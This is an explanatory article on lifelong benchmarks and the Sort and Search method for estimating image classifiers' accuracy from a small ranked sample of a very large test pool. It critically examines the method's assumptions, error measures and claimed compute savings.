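# Lifelong Benchmarks and Sort and Search: estimating a new model's results on a very large test pool

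## Why fixed test sets lose value, and how to build a larger pool

A lifelong benchmark is a pool of labelled test examples and a set of machine-learning models scored on them, both of which can grow over time. *Efficient Lifelong Model Evaluation in an Era of Rapid Progress* (Prabhu, Udandarao and colleagues, 2024) proposed it alongside Sort and Search, a method for estimating how a new model would do on the whole pool after running it on only a few examples. The paper first appeared in February 2024 under the title "Lifelong Benchmarks", and the final version appeared later that year at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference. Its experiments covered only image classifiers, which assign each picture to one class from a fixed list. They did not include foundation models, which are large models trained on broad data and then applied to many tasks, such as the language models behind chatbots.

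A benchmark is usually a fixed set of test examples plus a scoring rule. A test example is an item with a known right answer, such as a photograph labeled "cat", and a model's accuracy is the share of test examples it gets right. Since people mostly use benchmarks to choose between models, the order of the models often matters more than their scores. Rank correlation measures how well two orderings of the same models agree. It is 1 if the orders are identical, −1 if one is the exact reverse of the other, and around 0 if they are unrelated. Most of the material below comes from two image benchmarks, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. CIFAR-10 has ten classes and 10,000 test images of 32 by 32 pixels. ImageNet has a thousand classes, and researchers usually test on the 50,000 images in its validation set.

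### Three separate worries

Prabhu and colleagues argue for a growing pool mainly because years of repeated testing lead to overfitting, where methods suit the benchmark better than the task. This complaint often mixes three problems that have different causes.

Adaptive overfitting happens when researchers keep whatever scores well on one test set, until their methods fit its particular examples. Contamination happens when test examples get into the training data, so a model may have memorised the answers. Saturation happens when scores get so close to the top that the benchmark no longer separates good models. This can happen even without overfitting or contamination, because the models have mastered the task.

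### How much adaptive overfitting is there?

In theory, reusing a test set could cause a great deal of overfitting. Suppose someone tries k models on n test examples. If they fix all k models before seeing any score, the measured accuracies differ from the true ones by about √(log k / n). If each new model may depend on earlier scores, the error can grow to about √(k/n), according to *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019). With 1,000 models and 10,000 examples, and ignoring constants, these errors are about 3 and 30 percentage points. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) offers a statistical remedy and describes collecting fresh test data each time as the only safe approach known before it.

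Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) looked for the effect in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* by building new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. For CIFAR-10, they drew 2,000 new images from Tiny Images, the larger collection that supplied the originals. For ImageNet, they took Flickr photographs from roughly the original upload period, paid Amazon Mechanical Turk workers to pick out those showing the right class, and kept 10,000. They then ran classifiers from a decade of research on the old and new sets. Every model did worse on the new images, by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet.

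The pattern across models does not match overfitting. Later models had more chances to adapt to the old images, so overfitting would have made their gains smaller on the new ones. Instead, the new accuracy was about 1.69 times the old minus 72.7 points on CIFAR-10, and 1.11 times the old minus 20.2 points on ImageNet, so each point gained on the old set corresponded to more than one point on the new set. The order of the models hardly changed.

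Recht and colleagues think the new images were only slightly harder. In their sketch of how that would work, each image has a difficulty τ, each model has a skill s, and the chance of a right answer is Φ(s − τ), where Φ is the cumulative normal curve. If every image gets harder by the same amount, every model's accuracy falls but their ranking stays the same. Their CIFAR-10 figures fit this well. The best model fell from 98.4% to 95.5% and a much weaker one from 85.6% to 73.1%. Both drops correspond to a decrease of about 0.45 in s − τ, even though the second is much larger in percentage points.

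They concede that the slopes would be the same if test-set reuse had caused the same drop of a few points for every model. Ruling that out requires old and new examples from exactly the same source.

Kaggle, a platform for machine-learning competitions, splits each test set into a public part, whose scores contestants see throughout, and a private part that decides the winner. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) compared the two scores across 120 competitions, 34 of them scored by accuracy. In 29 of those 34, the average gaps between public and private accuracy were within about 2 points and scattered evenly around zero. The other five had very small test sets or a split that was not properly random. Among the top tenth of entries, public accuracy was about a point higher than private accuracy in one of the four largest competitions.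 Statistical tests found more discrepancy than chance would produce, so some overfitting probably occurred, but it was small even where contestants made 35,000 submissions. Roelofs and colleagues suggest 10,000 test examples as a reasonable minimum.

Mania and colleagues suggest that the damage is so far below the theoretical worst case because the models are so similar. They compared 66 ImageNet classifiers in pairs and measured the share of images that both got right or both got wrong. The average was 0.85, whereas independent mistakes would give 0.62. All 66 models got the same 27.8% of images right and the same 4.7% wrong. A test set can reliably measure more models when they are similar. By the standard calculation, 50,000 images are enough to measure about 257,000 models to within a percentage point, and accounting for similarity multiplies that number of models by four. This guarantee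 assumes that nobody chose the models in response to earlier scores, and a version that allows such choices needs stronger assumptions. *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (Feldman, Frostig and Hardt, 2019) also proves a smaller upper bound on the possible bias when there are many classes.

The result does not hold for every kind of tuning. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025), which studied automatic searches over a model's settings, found some adaptive overfitting in about 40% of runs. Still, the evidence for image classification makes adaptive overfitting a weak reason to build a bigger pool. The 11-point drop on ImageNet is a better reason. Careful replication of the test set changed every score by more than the gaps between the best models of a decade, so a classifier's score on one collection of images is a poor predictor of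 its score on another.

### Saturation and contamination

Saturation is easier to see. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) introduced a 2,500-question test because language models had passed 90% on MMLU, a popular multiple-choice exam across academic subjects. The new test left out any question that leading models could answer at the time, which partly explains why the best score on the full set was 8% in early 2025. By November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 74.2% with tools, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page. The exam still separates models, since the same page lists 67.7% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 57.2% for GPT-6 Astra, but most of the room for improvement disappeared in under two years.

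Top scores on other leaderboards are already close together. Amin (2026), in *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models*, found the top five coding models within 1.3 points of each other on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair, while their scores on a science-reasoning test spanned 9.1 points. Developers have also begun leaving old tests out of their reports. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) notes that GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 were released without MMLU scores, though developers may omit a score because of cost or positioning rather than saturation.

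Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, tried to measure saturation in 60 language benchmarks. They divide the score gap between the first and fifth models by its standard error to get R, and define saturation as exp(−R²). Twenty-nine benchmarks reached 0.7 or more, which means a gap of less than about 0.6 standard errors. That count depends heavily on the formula, which treats a test of n examples as if it had only √n. With the full n, only 18% of the benchmarks stay in the same one of five saturation bands. The ranking of benchmarks changes much less, with a rank correlation of 0.92 between the two versions. Larger test sets were less saturated, but part of this follows from the formula itself, because the standard error shrinks as n grows.

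Contamination is harder to detect from outside, since developers rarely share their training data. Akhtar and colleagues found that benchmarks with private test data were as saturated as public ones, but their comparison included only four private benchmarks, and saturation is at best an indirect sign of leaked answers. Models that can search the web may also find the answers during the test. According to the web page *Humanity's Last Exam*, a third-party digest, Anthropic blocked sites known to discuss the exam when testing its model Claude Mythos Preview, and marked an answer wrong if a review confirmed that the model had looked it up. Tools raised that model's score from 56.8% to 64.7%, so they account for little of the climb from 8%.

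A growing pool could relieve all three problems, but each requires different additions. Any new examples from the same source are enough to counter adaptive overfitting. Avoiding contamination requires examples newer than the model's training data, and these stop being clean once a later model trains on them. Relieving saturation requires examples harder than those already in the pool. More easy examples would narrow the error bars and help distinguish models with similar scores, but the scores would stay just as close to the ceiling.

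### The formal definition

Prabhu and colleagues write a lifelong benchmark as

B = (D, M, insert_D, insert_M, metrics).

D is an ordered list of labelled examples (x₁, y₁), …, (xₙ, yₙ), where x is an image and y its correct class. M is an ordered list of models f₁, …, fₘ, each of which predicts a class for an image. The operation insert_D adds one labelled example, insert_M adds one model, and metrics() returns a performance estimate for every model in M.

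The correctness table A has a row for each model and a column for each example. The entry A(i, j) is 1 if model i classifies example j correctly and 0 if it does not. The average of a row is that model's accuracy. The average of a column is the share of models that classified that example correctly, which is a natural measure of how easy the example is.

The simplest way to carry out metrics() is to run every model on every example again after each addition, which takes |D| × |M| model runs each time (the bars mean "number of items in"). Keeping the table avoids the repeats, so a new model needs only |D| runs and a new example only |M|. But filling the whole table still takes |D| × |M| runs. That is about 53 billion runs for the CIFAR-10 pool (1,697,682 examples and 31,250 models) and about 332 million for the ImageNet pool (1,986,310 examples and 167 models). Prabhu and colleagues put the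 computing time at 180 days on a single graphics processor, and they use Sort and Search to predict most of the results instead.

### What went into the two pools

Lifelong-CIFAR10 combines six test sets that other researchers had already published, and Lifelong-ImageNet combines twelve. Every set had to use the class labels of CIFAR-10 or ImageNet, so that existing classifiers could be tested without retraining. Duplicates were removed, and the images in Lifelong-CIFAR10 were shrunk to CIFAR-10's 32 by 32 pixels.

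| Pool | Source sets | Test examples | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifelong-CIFAR10 | CIFAR10-C (artificially corrupted images) | 950,000 | 56% |
| | CIFAR10-W (search-engine and AI-generated images) | 513,682 | 30% |
| | CINIC10 | 210,000 | 12% |
| | CIFAR10, CIFAR10.1, CIFAR10.2 | 24,000 | 1% |
| Lifelong-ImageNet | ImageNet-C (artificially corrupted images) | 900,000 | 45% |
| | LaionNet (images from the LAION web collection) | 677,597 | 34% |
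| | ImageNet, with greyscale and stylised versions | 150,000 | 8% |
| | SDNet (AI-generated images) | 98,706 | 5% |
| | Six others, including sketches and ImageNet-V2 | 160,007 | 8% |

Both pools include the re-collected images of Recht and colleagues, CIFAR10.1 and ImageNet-V2, but these make up a tiny part. The largest part of each pool is old public test images with noise, blur or similar damage added. CIFAR10-C alone contributes 95 altered versions of each of the 10,000 original test images, and deduplication did not remove them. The original validation images and their altered copies make up 53% of Lifelong-ImageNet.

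Such copies probably give little protection against contamination. A model that has memorised a photograph and its label may well recognise the photograph under a layer of noise. The copies also add less independent evidence than their number suggests, since 95 versions of a dog photograph all show the same dog. One of the Kaggle outliers had the same weakness, with a test set of about 4,000 brain recordings from seven people. The copies help more against saturation, because classifiers score much lower on corrupted images. But the added difficulty tests tolerance of noise, which is a different skill from recognising new objects. The pools depend mainly on LaionNet, CIFAR10-W and CINIC10 for new content.

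The two pools also do not grow. In an appendix, Prabhu and colleagues concede that the pools are therefore "not truly lifelong" and serve mainly to test Sort and Search at a large scale. The experiments examine whether one can score models with little compute on a very large pool, but they leave open whether a pool that keeps growing would hold off any of the three problems.

### Choices for a builder

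Anyone building a growing pool first has to decide what to add. Corrupted copies of existing images take little work to make and keep the original labels, while new images take more work to collect and someone has to label them.

The labelling rule strongly affects accuracy. Recht and colleagues made three versions of their ImageNet test set from the same Flickr candidates, all correctly labelled, and varied only how many Mechanical Turk workers had to agree that an image showed its class. Compared with the original test set, accuracy was 2.1 points higher on the images workers picked most often (93% of the time on average) and 11.8 points lower on images picked 73% of the time. If a pool added one batch under a strict rule and the next under a loose one, every model's accuracy would shift for reasons unrelated to the models, so a score would mean little without the date of the pool and the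 rule used for each batch.

The scoring must also stay uniform, or the columns of the correctness table won't be comparable. Each pool has a single list of classes, and every answer counts as either right or wrong. Tasks with graded scores, such as translation quality, can fit the same table only if the builder picks a pass mark and converts every score to 1 or 0, which loses the difference between a near miss and a bad failure.

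## Ranking the examples and estimating a new model's results

Prabhu and colleagues modelled Sort and Search on computerized adaptive testing, in which a computer chooses an exam's questions according to the answers so far. A test taker gets a harder question after a right answer and an easier one after a wrong answer. Questions far above or below a person's level reveal little, so an exam without them can be shorter and just as precise. Prabhu and colleagues cite the GRE, an admissions exam for graduate schools, as one example, though it adapts by section rather than after each question. According to ETS's *Understanding Your GRE General Test Scores*, the computer picks the second section of the verbal or quantitative test based on the results of the first, and all questions within a section count equally.

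Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, applied the question-by-question version to language models. They give each question a difficulty b and a discrimination a, which is how sharply the chance of a right answer rises with ability. A model of ability θ answers correctly with probability

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))).

A question's information about the model's ability θ is a²p(1 − p), which is largest when the question's difficulty equals that ability. The method therefore estimates the ability, selects the unused question with the most information at that estimate, updates the estimate, and repeats until the budget runs out. On MMLU, this gave steadier scores during training than random selection with fifty times as many questions, and the scores also better predicted how models would rank on a related benchmark. The steadiness came from choosing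 questions adaptively, while the better predictions came from scoring models by ability instead of accuracy.

Sort and Search does not adapt in this sense, because the tester picks examples at even intervals along a ranking from easy to hard before the new model has answered anything. This wastes some runs on examples that are much too easy or too hard for the model, but all the examples can run in one batch, and every model tested on the same number of examples gets the same ones. *Are We Testing Too Much?* (Ling, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 119 papers on more efficient evaluation, points out that adaptive tests take longer because each round has to wait for the last, and that models get different questions, which makes the models harder to compare directly.

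### The ideal ranking

Suppose that the images in a pool had a perfect order of difficulty. Every model would get all the images right up to some point and all of them wrong after it. That point is the model's cut-off. Real results never fit this pattern exactly, so Sort looks for the order that comes closest:

(P*, Y*) = argmin ‖AP − Y‖, over all permitted P and Y.

A is the correctness table for m models and n images. P is a permutation matrix, an n × n table of 0s and 1s with a single 1 in each row and column, so AP is A with its columns rearranged. Y has the same shape as A, but each of its rows must be a run of 1s followed by a run of 0s, and the length of the run of 1s can differ between models. Since all the entries are 0 or 1, ‖AP − Y‖ is the number of places where the rearranged results differ from Y.

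The ideal pattern is an extreme case of the curve that Hofmann and colleagues use, in which the discrimination a is very large for every question. The chance of a right answer then jumps from 0 to 1 when a model's ability passes the question's difficulty.

A small example has four models and six images:

| | a | b | c | d | e | f |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
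| Model 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Model 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Model 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Models correct | 4 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 1 |

In the order a, c, e, b, f, d, models 2 and 3 fit the pattern perfectly, and models 1 and 4 each have one result out of place, so the total is 2. No order has a lower total. Model 3 got c right but not e, while model 4 got e right but not c, so any order leaves at least one of those results out of place. Models 1 and 4 differ in the same way on b and f, which puts at least one more result out of place.

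A computer can try all 720 possible orders of six images, but it cannot try every order of two million, and nobody knows a fast method that always works. Jiao, Ravi and Gatterbauer (2016), in *Algorithms for Automatic Ranking of Participants and Tasks in an Anonymized Contest*, study the same problem with students and exam questions in place of models and images. In graph theory the problem is called Chain Editing, and Drange, Dregi and colleagues (2015), in *On the Threshold of Intractability*, proved it NP-complete. A fast method for every case would therefore also give fast methods for a huge family of problems for which people have failed to find one in decades of trying.

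The problem is hard because the best order of the students and the best order of the questions must be found at once. Jiao and colleagues show that if either order is already known, the other can be found quickly, so the 0s and 1s in P, which Prabhu and colleagues blame, can't be the only reason for the difficulty. Prabhu and colleagues therefore alternate between improving P with Y fixed and improving Y with P fixed. This can stop at a good order that isn't the best one.

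The order with the fewest mismatches is not necessarily the true order of difficulty. Singleton and Booth (2021), in *Rankings for Bipartite Tournaments via Chain Editing*, prove that it is the most likely true order if lucky successes and unlucky failures are equally common and happen independently. Neither condition fits the image pools well. A blind guess among ImageNet's thousand classes is almost never right, but a model may well fail on an easy image. A model that fails on one noisy copy of a photograph will also probably fail on similar copies. Minimising mismatches is still a reasonable way to summarise the table.

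### Three ways to sort

**Sorting by sum** ranks the images by how many models got them right. In the example, the counts for a to f are 4, 1, 3, 0, 3 and 1, which gives the order a, c, e, b, f, d, with ties between c and e and between b and f. The main experiments use this method.

Ties are unavoidable in a large pool. The ranking for Lifelong-ImageNet used 50 models, so an image's number of successes could only range from 0 to 50, and on average about 39,000 images shared each of these 51 counts. The order of tied images can change the number of mismatches. In the example, putting e before c raises it from 2 to 3, although swapping b and f makes no difference. Counting successes also ignores which models succeeded. Images b and f have one success each, but f's came from the best model and b's from a weaker one.

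**Sorting by confidence sum** replaces each 1 or 0 with the probability that the model gave to the correct class. If those probabilities add up to 2.9 for c and 2.4 for e, c goes first. Exact ties almost disappear. But confidence isn't directly comparable across models, and a model that is overconfident about everything adds to the sums without providing much information about difficulty.

**Recursive sorting by sum** tries to break the ties using the 1s and 0s. It starts from the order by sum and finds each model's cut-off. Within each tied group, it then counts right answers again, using only the models whose cut-offs fall inside that group, and reorders the images by the new counts. It can repeat this within any ties that remain. In the example, only model 3 has its cut-off between c and e. It got c right and e wrong, so c stays in front. Model 4 keeps b ahead of f for the same reason.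 The order in this example was already as good as possible, so Prabhu and colleagues' claim that every round strictly improves the fit is too strong.

None of the three has an equivalent of the discrimination score that Hofmann and colleagues use, so they handle bad labels differently. Hofmann and colleagues found that many questions with low discrimination were mislabelled, and their method rarely picks such questions because information grows with the square of discrimination, a². Sort and Search treats a mislabelled image that most models "fail" as a hard image and places it near the end of the ranking, where even spacing gives it the same chance of selection as its neighbours.

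### Search

Once the ranking exists, testing a new model takes four steps:

1. Choose a budget n′, the number of images to run, and take that many at even intervals along the ranking.
2. Run the model on them, in order from easy to hard, and score each right answer +1 and each wrong answer −1.
3. Keep a running total, and put the cut-off where the total is highest.
4. Apply the same fraction to the whole ranking. Predict that the model gets everything before the cut-off right and everything after it wrong.

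Suppose the pool has 800 ranked images and the budget is 8, so each tested image stands for 100. The model's results are 1 1 0 1 1 0 0 0.

| Tested image | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Result | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Running total | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Errors if the cut-off comes after this image | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

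The total peaks at the fifth image. Five eighths of 800 is 500, so the prediction is that the model gets the first 500 images right and the other 300 wrong, an accuracy of 62.5%. The model got four of the eight tested images right, or 50%. The predicted accuracy is higher because it counts every image up to the cut-off as right, including the third tested image, which the model got wrong.

The highest total always gives the fewest errors on the tested images. If the model got T of them right in all, and R of the first k, a cut-off after the k-th makes k − R errors before it and T − R after it. The sum is T − (2R − k), and 2R − k is the running total at k. T is the same for every cut-off, so the errors are lowest where the running total is highest. (The published proof starts from the same error count but then relies on a condition that a cut-off at the very end of the ranking always meets,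 whether or not it is the best one. The theorem is still true, by the argument just given.)

The running total also makes the search fast, because it requires only one pass over the n results. Recounting the errors for each possible cut-off would take about n² steps.

The published code listing has an error that matters when the budget is small. It counts the peak's position from zero, as Python does, so the fifth image has position 4 and the listing gives 4/8 instead of 5/8. A model that got all eight images right would get an estimate of 87.5%. The error lowers each estimate by 1/n′, which is 12.5 percentage points with 8 images but only 0.1 with 1,024. The search also has to allow a cut-off before the first image, where the total is 0, for a model that gets nearly everything wrong.

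Two peaks can also be equally high. For example, results of 1 1 0 1 0 0 0 0 give a total of 2 after both the second and the fourth image. Accuracies of 25% and 50% then fit equally well, and the estimate depends on the tie-breaking rule.

If the ranking were perfect, even spacing would limit the error in the estimated cut-off, because the true cut-off would lie between two neighbouring tested images. With 1,024 tests on Lifelong-ImageNet, that gap is about 1,940 images, or 0.1% of the pool. A random sample of the same size could leave a much larger gap around the cut-off.

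With a perfect ranking, an adaptive search would need far fewer tests still. It would test the middle image, move to the harder half after a right answer or the easier half after a wrong one, and repeat. About 21 tests would locate the cut-off among two million images. However, a single fluke at the start would send the search into the wrong half for good. Spreading the tests along the whole ranking requires more of them, but it prevents any single result from deciding the estimate.

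### Adding new examples

New images added to the pool also have to be placed in the ranking. Running all 31,250 models on each new image would be slow, so Prabhu and colleagues use the same method with the roles of models and images swapped. They rank the models by accuracy, run a few from evenly spaced positions in that ranking on the new image, and look for the cut-off where the right answers stop.

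Suppose ten models from a pool of 1,000 are run on a new image, in order from most to least accurate. If the results are 1 1 0 1 1 1 0 0 0 0, the running total peaks at the sixth result. The method therefore predicts that the top 600 models get the image right and the other 400 get it wrong. It then ranks the image with those that about 60% of models got right, using ten runs instead of 1,000.

The order has to start with the most accurate model, because the search requires the 1s to come first. The paper's text describes sorting from least to most accurate, but its code listing sorts them correctly. Sorting by sum is enough because each model's accuracy comes from more than a million images, so exact ties are rare.

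The method assumes that if a weak model gets an image right, stronger ones will too. When only the weaker models get an image right, no cut-off between success and failure fits the results well. For example, if the results are 0 0 0 1 1 1 from the strongest model to the weakest, with 1 for a correct answer, the best predictions are that every model succeeds or that none does, and each is wrong for three of the six models. The builder also has to keep old models working so that they can be run on images added later.

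### Time and memory

Sorting n counts takes time proportional to n log n, which for two million images is negligible compared with the time needed to run a neural network on them. Prabhu and colleagues say the method needs only two one-dimensional arrays, each with one number per image, and less than 100 megabytes of memory. This is plausible, since two arrays of two million eight-byte numbers take about 32 megabytes. The full correctness table for Lifelong-CIFAR10 takes about 6.6 gigabytes even with one bit per entry, but sorting by sum doesn't need the whole table in memory, because a program can add up the counts one model at a time.

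Lifelong Benchmarks contrasts Sort and Search with Anchor Points and tinyBenchmarks, which group similar examples and test a new model on a few from each group. According to the paper, both need memory that grows with the square of the number of examples, which would exceed 10 terabytes for these pools. That figure is about right for a method that stores a number for every pair of images, since 1.7 million images make about 2.9 trillion entries, or 11.5 terabytes at four bytes each. But some standard grouping algorithms avoid this by comparing each example with only a limited number of group centres, so the memory problem may come more from particular implementations than from grouping itself.

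Running the models takes most of the computing time. With a budget of 2,048 examples, a new model needs roughly 830 times fewer runs than on the full Lifelong-CIFAR10 pool, and 970 times fewer than on Lifelong-ImageNet. Prabhu and colleagues say this cuts the 180 days of computing to 5 hours. Their comparison leaves out the models that supply the ranking, 6,000 for Lifelong-CIFAR10 and 50 for Lifelong-ImageNet, which have to run on the whole pool first. If these take about as long to run as the others, they account for roughly 39 of the 180 days. They only have to run once, so this time matters less as the number of models tested afterwards grows.

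### Feeding the predictions back

After each search, the builder can add the predicted row to the correctness table as if it were a real result. Prabhu and colleagues argue that errors do not accumulate when new models' estimates rely on earlier ones, because a predicted row can never change the ranking of the examples.

In the small example, the counts in ranked order are 4, 3, 3, 1, 1, 0. If a new model's cut-off falls after the third image, its prediction adds 1 to each of the first three counts, giving 5, 4, 4, 1, 1, 0. Any prediction adds 1 to every image before the cut-off and nothing to the rest, so the order stays the same as long as ties keep their old order. Prabhu and colleagues also added models to Lifelong-ImageNet one after another, treating each prediction as true, and the order did not change. This result follows from the arithmetic, so the experiment is mostly a check on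 the code.

The same arithmetic means that new models' results never improve the ranking. Any mistakes in the original order stay there and affect every later estimate, and some come to look better supported than they are. For example, if a new model's cut-off falls between c and e, their counts change from 3 and 3 to 4 and 3, and an arbitrary choice between tied images now looks like a real difference in difficulty. By contrast, Prabhu and colleagues say that one attraction of adaptive exams for people is that the questions' difficulty ratings get more accurate as more people take the test.

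Storing the real results for the tested images would help only a little, because a budget of 2,048 images covers about 0.1% of Lifelong-ImageNet, and evenly spaced sampling picks nearly the same images each time. To keep the ranking up to date, a builder would have to run some of the new models on the whole pool, or on a large random part of it, and sort again using those results.

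## Checking how far the estimates can be trusted

Prabhu and colleagues tested Sort and Search on models whose full results they already had, splitting them at random into two groups. They used the first group, 6,000 models for Lifelong-CIFAR10 and 50 for Lifelong-ImageNet, to order the images. The second group, 25,250 and 117 models respectively, stood in for new models. Sort and Search used each of these models' results on some of the images to predict its results on the whole pool, and the researchers compared the predictions with the real results. They started with 8 images and kept doubling the number up to 32,768.

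A random split is easier than real use, because the test models resemble the ranking models. All 31,250 CIFAR-10 classifiers come from a part of *NATS-Bench* (2020), a collection for research on automatic network design. That part has 15,625 designs, exactly half the number of classifiers, so each design probably appears twice, and about one test model in five would share its design with a ranking model. Real use is also harder because new models are often stronger than all earlier ones. *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark* (Zhang, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) tested eleven ways of predicting language-model scores from a few examples, and all of them did much worse on models stronger than those they had learned from.

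### Errors on single images

These experiments mainly measure example-level error, the share of images for which the method wrongly predicts whether the model is right. Accuracy error is the gap between a model's estimated and true accuracy. Prabhu and colleagues consider it unreliable because wrong predictions can cancel out. Suppose a model's real results on six images are 0 0 0 1 1 1, where 1 means right and 0 means wrong, and the prediction is 1 1 1 0 0 0. Both contain three 1s, so the estimated accuracy is correct even though every prediction is wrong. More generally, for a model with accuracy a, a prediction with no accuracy error can still be wrong on a share of the images as large as 2 × min(a, 1 − a).

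Lifelong Benchmarks also measures, on its two pools, how large the example-level error can be when the accuracy estimate is exact. It takes each model's true accuracy and predicts that the model gets that share of the images right, counting from the front of the list, apparently without sorting the images by difficulty. The accuracy error was zero by design, but the example-level error was 0.4 to 0.5. Sort and Search, which was not given the true accuracy, had an example-level error of 0.15 to 0.17 with about 100 images.

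That comparison is too easy. If the predicted successes have nothing to do with the real ones, the expected error for a model with accuracy a is 2a(1 − a), which is between 0.4 and 0.5 for any accuracy from about 28% to 72%. A constant guess that the model is always right or always wrong, whichever fits better, would be harder to beat, with an error of min(a, 1 − a). The best models on Lifelong-ImageNet get about 70% of the images right, so a constant guess has an error of about 0.30 for them. For a model with 10% accuracy, the error is 0.10. An example-level error of 0.16 would be a big improvement for a strong model and no improvement for a very weak one, and an average over all models hides this difference.

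In the February 2024 preprint, Prabhu and colleagues also reported a measure that corrects for this, Cohen's kappa:

κ = (agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Agreement is the share of correct predictions, or 1 minus the example-level error. Chance agreement is the agreement expected between two unrelated sets of results with the same numbers of 1s as the predictions and the actual results. If each set is 90% 1s, chance agreement is 82%. Predicting the same result for every image gives a kappa of 0, however accurate the model is, and perfect predictions give 1. The final paper dropped kappa, which makes its error figures harder to interpret.

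### What lowered the error

The error fell quickly as the budget grew, then levelled off. Prabhu and colleagues fitted the curve E = ae^(−bn′) + c, where E is the error and n′ is the budget, and found b to be 0.04 on one pool and 0.02 on the other. The part of the error above c therefore halves with every 17 extra images on the first pool and every 35 on the second. After a few hundred images, almost all the remaining error is c, which a larger budget cannot reduce.

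They compared several versions of the method on Lifelong-ImageNet:

| Comparison | Difference in example-level error |
|---|---|
| Sort and Search instead of CopyNearest&Expand | 1 point lower with 8,192 images |
| Even spacing instead of random picks | 5 points lower with 8 images, about the same with many |
| 50 ranking models instead of 10 | 2 points lower once the error has levelled off |
| Sorting by confidence sum instead of by sum | Higher |
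| Recursive sorting instead of sorting by sum | 0.5 points lower above 1,024 images |

CopyNearest&Expand runs the new model on random images, finds the ranking model with the most similar results on them, and copies that model's results for the rest of the pool. Prabhu and colleagues adapted it from *Anchor Points* (2023), where this approach worked well even when the nearest model was chosen using only ten random examples. Sort and Search's estimates stopped improving at 1,024 images, compared with 32,768 for CopyNearest&Expand. With 512 images, Sort and Search did better using ten ranking models than CopyNearest&Expand did using 50. On Lifelong-ImageNet, one percentage point of accuracy is nearly 20,000 images.

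Copying is limited by how closely the nearest earlier model matches the new one, so having only 50 models to copy from is a disadvantage. Copying might have done much better on Lifelong-CIFAR10, which has 6,000 closely related models to choose from, but the published comparison covers only Lifelong-ImageNet.

Prabhu and colleagues contradict themselves on recursive sorting. They report a half-point gain from one chart, then cite the same chart as evidence that recursive sorting did not improve performance. Even if the gain is real, it is small compared with the remaining error.

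The researchers tested the method for adding new images only on Lifelong-CIFAR10. They ranked the models by their results on about 1.2 million images and treated the half million images of CIFAR10-W as new. Running 64 of the 31,250 models on each new image was enough to predict the results of all of them with an error below 0.15. They report a 10,000-fold saving, but running 64 models instead of 31,250 is a saving of about 490-fold. A comparison with a constant guess would also be useful. If 90% of the models get an image right, predicting that all of them do has an error of only 0.10.

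### What the saving includes

The saving of about 1,000 times that Prabhu and colleagues report leaves out the full runs of the ranking models. These make up 19% of the models for Lifelong-CIFAR10 and 30% for Lifelong-ImageNet. If all models take equally long, their full runs use about 27 of the 140 days of computing for Lifelong-CIFAR10 and 12 of the 40 for Lifelong-ImageNet. Including these runs reduces the saving in computing time across both pools to about 4.6 times.

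The time saved grows as more models are tested. On Lifelong-ImageNet, a full run takes an average of 5.7 hours per model, and a run on 2,048 images takes about 21 seconds. After 1,000 new models, the total running time, including the 50 full runs, would be about a twentieth of the time needed to test every model in full. Using ten ranking models instead of 50 would cut the time for the initial full runs from 12 days to about 2.4, but would add the 2 points of error shown in the table.

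Any method that runs a new model on 2,048 images saves the same amount of computation on that model. One such method is to average the results on a random sample, which needs no ranking models. The full runs of the ranking models are worth doing only if the ranking provides something that the plain average does not.

### Accuracy and the order of the models

Many benchmark users need only a model's accuracy or rank, so errors on single images do not matter to them if the errors cancel out. The predictions for single images also contain less detail than their number suggests, because each model's predictions depend only on its cut-off. Two models with the same cut-off get identical predictions on all two million images, even if one is better at sketches and the other at blurred photographs.

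The cut-off can also give the wrong accuracy, however large the budget. With enough images, it settles where the model stops being right more often than wrong. For example, a hypothetical model that gets 90% of the easiest 60% of images right and 30% of the others has an accuracy of 0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 30% = 66%. The running total rises through the easiest 60% of images and then falls, so the best cut-off is at 60%, which is also the estimated accuracy. The predictions are wrong for the easy images the model gets wrong, which are 6% of the pool, and for the hard images it gets right, which are 12%. Even if the model were run on the whole pool, the example-level error would be the sum of these, 0.18, and the accuracy error would be the difference, 6 points.

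A plain average has no such problem. For the same model and 2,048 random images, its standard error (the typical size of the error due to chance) is

√(0.66 × 0.34 / 2,048) ≈ 0.0105,

or about 1 percentage point. Averaging the results on 2,048 evenly spaced images from the ranking would do slightly better, with a standard error of about 0.8 points, because the sample always contains the right mix of easy and hard images. Anyone who has run Sort and Search already has these results, so the average costs nothing extra. Small budgets are harder for random sampling. On MMLU, it matched the grouping method tinyBenchmarks at 500 questions but was less reliable at 100 or fewer, according to *How Reliable is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?* (2025).

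Only the preprint gives detailed results on accuracy. With 1,024 images, Prabhu and colleagues found that estimated and true accuracy had a Pearson correlation of 0.96 on Lifelong-CIFAR10 and 0.97 on Lifelong-ImageNet. This correlation measures how closely the pairs of values follow a straight line, with 1 for a perfect fit. It does not reveal a constant bias, since estimates that were all exactly 6 percentage points too low would still have a correlation of 1.

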